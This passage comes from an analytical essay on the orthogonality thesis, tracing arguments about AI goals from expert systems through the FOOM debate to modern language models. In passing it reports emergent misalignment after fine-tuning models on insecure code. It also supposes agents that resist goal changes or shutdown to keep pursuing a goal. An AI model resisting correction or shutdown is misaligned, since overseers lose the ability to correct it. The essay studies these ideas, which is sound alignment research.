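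The comparison with teaching was also less clear than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version in which users request insecure code for educational purposes, and the model gave a significant number of misaligned answers when the test questions contained similar statements about education. Having a good reason to write the insecure code had limited the spread to other goals but not prevented it.

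## What the history implies for arguments about AI goals

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed describing an intelligent system only by what it knows, what its goals are and what actions it can take. He connected these with one rule, that a system selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People use such descriptions all the time. If a friend wants to have dinner at a restaurant and knows where it is, others expect the friend to turn up, without needing a theory of how brains work.

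Newell kept goals "structurally distinguished" from everything else an agent knows, so he assumed that the goals could change while the knowledge stayed the same. But his description leaves out the work of using knowledge, because it treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it has stored. By that standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position, whether the goal is to win or to lose.

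Real players don't have this knowledge, so Newell paired this description with a lower-level one, in which data structures hold the knowledge and processes retrieve it. His slogan was "Representation = Knowledge + Access". In the town example, the street map already implies every entry in the station table, and the table only gives quicker access. Newell did not expect the tidy division into knowledge and goals to hold at this lower level, where he thought the parts were probably intricate and interlocked.

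The distinction helps explain MYCIN's trouble with teaching. Its strategy was hidden in the order of its rules' conditions, so that knowledge was present but hard to access. The reasons behind the rules were missing from the system, and no reorganisation could have supplied them.

### The argument from history

The fall of GPS and the success of expert systems suggest an argument against the idea that a highly intelligent system could have any goal:

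1. High competence needs a great deal of knowledge.
2. The goal for which people build or train a system shapes that knowledge.
3. A system that receives a new goal therefore loses most of its competence.

The claim that competence requires knowledge, which DENDRAL's builders called the knowledge principle, has the best support. The planner FF did well without hand-written advice, but it had a complete description of every action, which planners rarely get outside test problems.

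The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this claim in late 2008, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, their main subject was "FOOM", a sudden leap in the intelligence of a single AI. Yudkowsky thought such a leap was likely at some point and could take weeks or even hours. A leap from a better design is less plausible if intelligence depends mainly on a large stock of accumulated knowledge.

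Hanson drew this lesson from Douglas Lenat, who co-wrote the paper that set out the Knowledge Principle. Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that tried to improve its own methods. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson summarized Lenat's conclusion from EURISKO as "architecture is overrated". On this view, AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat went on to start Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people search quickly.

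Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. By 2011, he acknowledged that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format. Language models later learned far more from ordinary text. This supports Hanson's view that content matters, but not the expectation that people would have to write it down for machines. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson's predictions did a little better overall, although some readers scored individual predictions the other way.

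Nothing in this debate ties the content to a particular goal. Lenat meant Cyc to be a shared resource for many programs, so Hanson's main example is knowledge meant for general use. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described intelligence as a large collection of tools that are not fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. But a tool can be specific to one kind of work and still serve many goals.

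In some of these cases the goal shaped the system's knowledge, and in others it did not. MYCIN's rules and MuZero's model leave out things their original goals did not require. DENDRAL's theory of fragmentation and the action descriptions in STRIPS don't favour any one goal in their domains. Language models fall somewhere in between. GPT-4's pretraining gave it knowledge for many uses but also made it much better at common ciphers than at rare ones.

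The claim that a system loses its competence when given a new goal is the weakest of the three. FF computes new guidance for each goal, and the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin more often after a tiny fraction of its original training. Adapting MYCIN for teaching is the best example of a change that took a lot of work, but even then the basic medical associations were still usable.

Even if all three claims were true, they would not show that intelligence restricts which goals an agent can have. They are about giving a new goal to an existing system, but the idea they are meant to refute is about which systems could exist. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each variant of chess, including one with a different way to win. If each network had been useless at every other variant, each variant would still have had a strong player.

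So three questions need separate answers: whether a capable agent with a given goal could exist, what resources it would take to build one or redirect an existing agent toward that goal, and which agents developers are likely to produce.

### Which agents could exist

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

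He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy in practice.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally and defended a narrower version. He claimed that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that just checking them would cripple the agent.

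Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that does about as well as possible at any goal expressible as a score for outcomes. AIXI could never run on a real computer because it would need unlimited computing power, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent like it to design a smaller one that could run in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, a capable agent with that goal can exist. Anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with high intelligence must believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem.

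This shows how much a critic has to claim, but it isn't quite a proof. A perfect designer can only produce the best real agent for a goal, and the best might still be bad at it. Some goals are simply too hard, as Bylander's results on planning suggest. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* deals with this by limiting the claim to goals that are computationally manageable. It then distinguishes two versions:

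- The weak version is that an agent with such a goal exists somewhere among all possible designs.
- The strong version is that the agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the task itself requires.

To make the strong version plausible, Arbital imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at it. The agent would also do scientific research, even without curiosity, because it would see that research leads to more paperclips.

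An agent with a narrow but ambitious goal would have a reason to acquire broad knowledge through research, which weakens the argument from history. But the agent could act on that reason only if it already understood what research is for. A navigation program that has only the station table, for example, could not plan a survey of the rest of the town.

Some critics have reasons unrelated to expert systems for denying that a highly intelligent agent could have just any goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI able to take over the world would know a lot of mathematics, and could work out moral facts in much the same way. In his paper, Bostrom anticipates this objection and replies that even if every fully rational agent acts on the moral facts it understands, an agent might be excellent at planning but lack something else that full rationality requires.

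### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, their term for the ability to find means to given ends. They object to its role in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. That argument also assumes that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think such an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider it in a wider setting. A superhuman chess program finds excellent moves but cannot consider anything beyond the board.

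To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it must be able to work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. For its goal to stay fixed, it must apparently never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a system capable of one of these thoughts should be incapable of the other. They conclude that the usual argument is unsound, though they accept that purely instrumental AI could still do great damage.

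But an agent can have a thought without acting on it. A language model can easily write either of these sentences, yet GPT-4o began giving harmful answers after a little training on insecure code. Reflection might also leave a goal unchanged. Arbital points out that an agent wanting paperclips would judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally refuse the change.

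Müller and Cannon stress that people revise their goals after thinking about them. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that a superintelligent AI would keep whatever goal it started with. It is a much weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible agents would keep theirs.

### What flexibility costs

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) concerns a different property, the ability of one agent to switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. This is close to what retargeting requires. The most flexible design separates the world model, planner and reward function, so a developer can replace the reward function without changing the rest.

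Millidge objects that this flexibility requires far more computation, because the agent has to plan from scratch instead of following a stored policy. An agent that has to be ready for any goal must also keep information it may never use. Millidge therefore sees full separability as one end of a trade-off and thinks it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal case.

The trade-off is real, but its size depends on what one counts. The town's map takes up only about 50% more space than the station table, and shortcuts greatly reduce the work of searching it. A learning agent also needs far fewer resources to prepare for a long list of rewards than for every conceivable reward.

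Millidge suggests that how steep this trade-off is will determine whether the future has a few very general systems or many specialised ones. The trade-off appears less steep than the builders of expert systems had reason to expect, since language models compete with specialised systems even at controlling robots. A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive* says that language models are flexible only across goals that a human might plausibly have, because those are the goals in their training text.

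Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Millidge that this has little to do with the orthogonality thesis. The agents it describes need not resemble each other at all, let alone be identical except for a small component labelled "goals", as long as each of them could exist. Byrnes also thought it obvious that agents with different goals but the same computing power would learn different things. One might know more about metallurgy and another more about prime numbers.

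Byrnes and Millidge can both be right. Designing an agent for any goal is different from switching its goal later, and this distinction resolves most of their dispute. Byrnes said he agreed with the substance of the post, and Millidge moved the distinction from a footnote into the main text. The distinction also makes the argument from history much weaker, since goals can shape what agents know without limiting how capable they are.

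### What training is likely to produce

We can infer very little about which goals real systems will have from a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls "orthogonality" a poor name for such a weak claim. People can easily take the word to mean that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in practice, as if developers picked each system's goals at random.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but he also claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim does not follow from the thesis, and language models are evidence against it. They learn a good deal of human morality from text, whereas nobody has an equally easy way to make a highly capable system that cares only about paperclips.

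*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that orthogonality does not apply to language models at all. A model selects answers that are likely to satisfy its users, so the answers usually have to be both correct and good. It also chooses intermediate steps because they seem plausible, not just because they could lead to the goal. On this account, a language model would avoid the extreme measures that people fear from a paperclip maximiser.

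This is a reasonable account of how language models behave by default, but it doesn't establish what they could be like. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o's apparent values much worse, seemingly without destroying its general skills. Reinforcement learning might also weaken a model's preference for steps a person would take, because it rewards whatever gets results.

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* proposes asking whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence with a given specific goal. It says the evidence so far suggests they could not. Models that fold proteins do nothing else, and chess programs can only play chess. Language prediction has led to more general skill, but the essay adds that language models still do poorly with images and in physical environments. The recent results with simulated robots have made much of that last point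 outdated.

The other examples are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow skill, but an agent can have a narrow final goal without narrow training. A developer who wanted a paperclip maximiser could start with a model pretrained on text about almost everything and then train it to make paperclips. It is uncertain whether the resulting agent would pursue that goal reliably or pick up other goals. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that such side effects are a serious possibility.

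John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) gives a reason to expect training to produce reusable skill even when the final goal never changes. A general-purpose search takes a problem as input and looks for a solution, as a route-finding program accepts any start and destination. Large problems contain smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program might first use the same method to plan a drive to Sacramento. A system with one ambitious goal therefore has to handle many temporary goals, and one search procedure for all of them is more efficient than a separate procedure for each.

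Such a search also needs guidance to be fast enough. Wentworth expected some of that guidance to be specific to the environment but not to the goal, such as knowing which obstacles tend to block many routes. Other guidance could come from general methods for producing rules of thumb, such as solving an easier version of the problem first. FF does this when it ignores delete lists, and GPS had already applied one procedure to a goal and all its subgoals. But people designed both searches, whereas Wentworth argues that training would produce something similar by itself.

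The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Researchers could edit the Sokoban network's plans but found no way to edit its goal, and MuZero's learned model was unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. These systems were each trained on a single game or even a single task, where the same subproblems recur, so storing the answers may have worked well enough.

GPT-6 Astra's success at games without instructions is closer to the case Wentworth had in mind, since the model had to find new subgoals and plan for them, but we can't tell from its scores whether it used one general search or many specialised tricks. Wentworth's argument suggests that training on one sufficiently varied goal should make a system easier to redirect, while Millidge's suggests that specialising in that goal should make it harder. Researchers could test this by training systems on one such goal for increasing lengths of time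 and measuring how much extra training each system needs to pursue a new goal.
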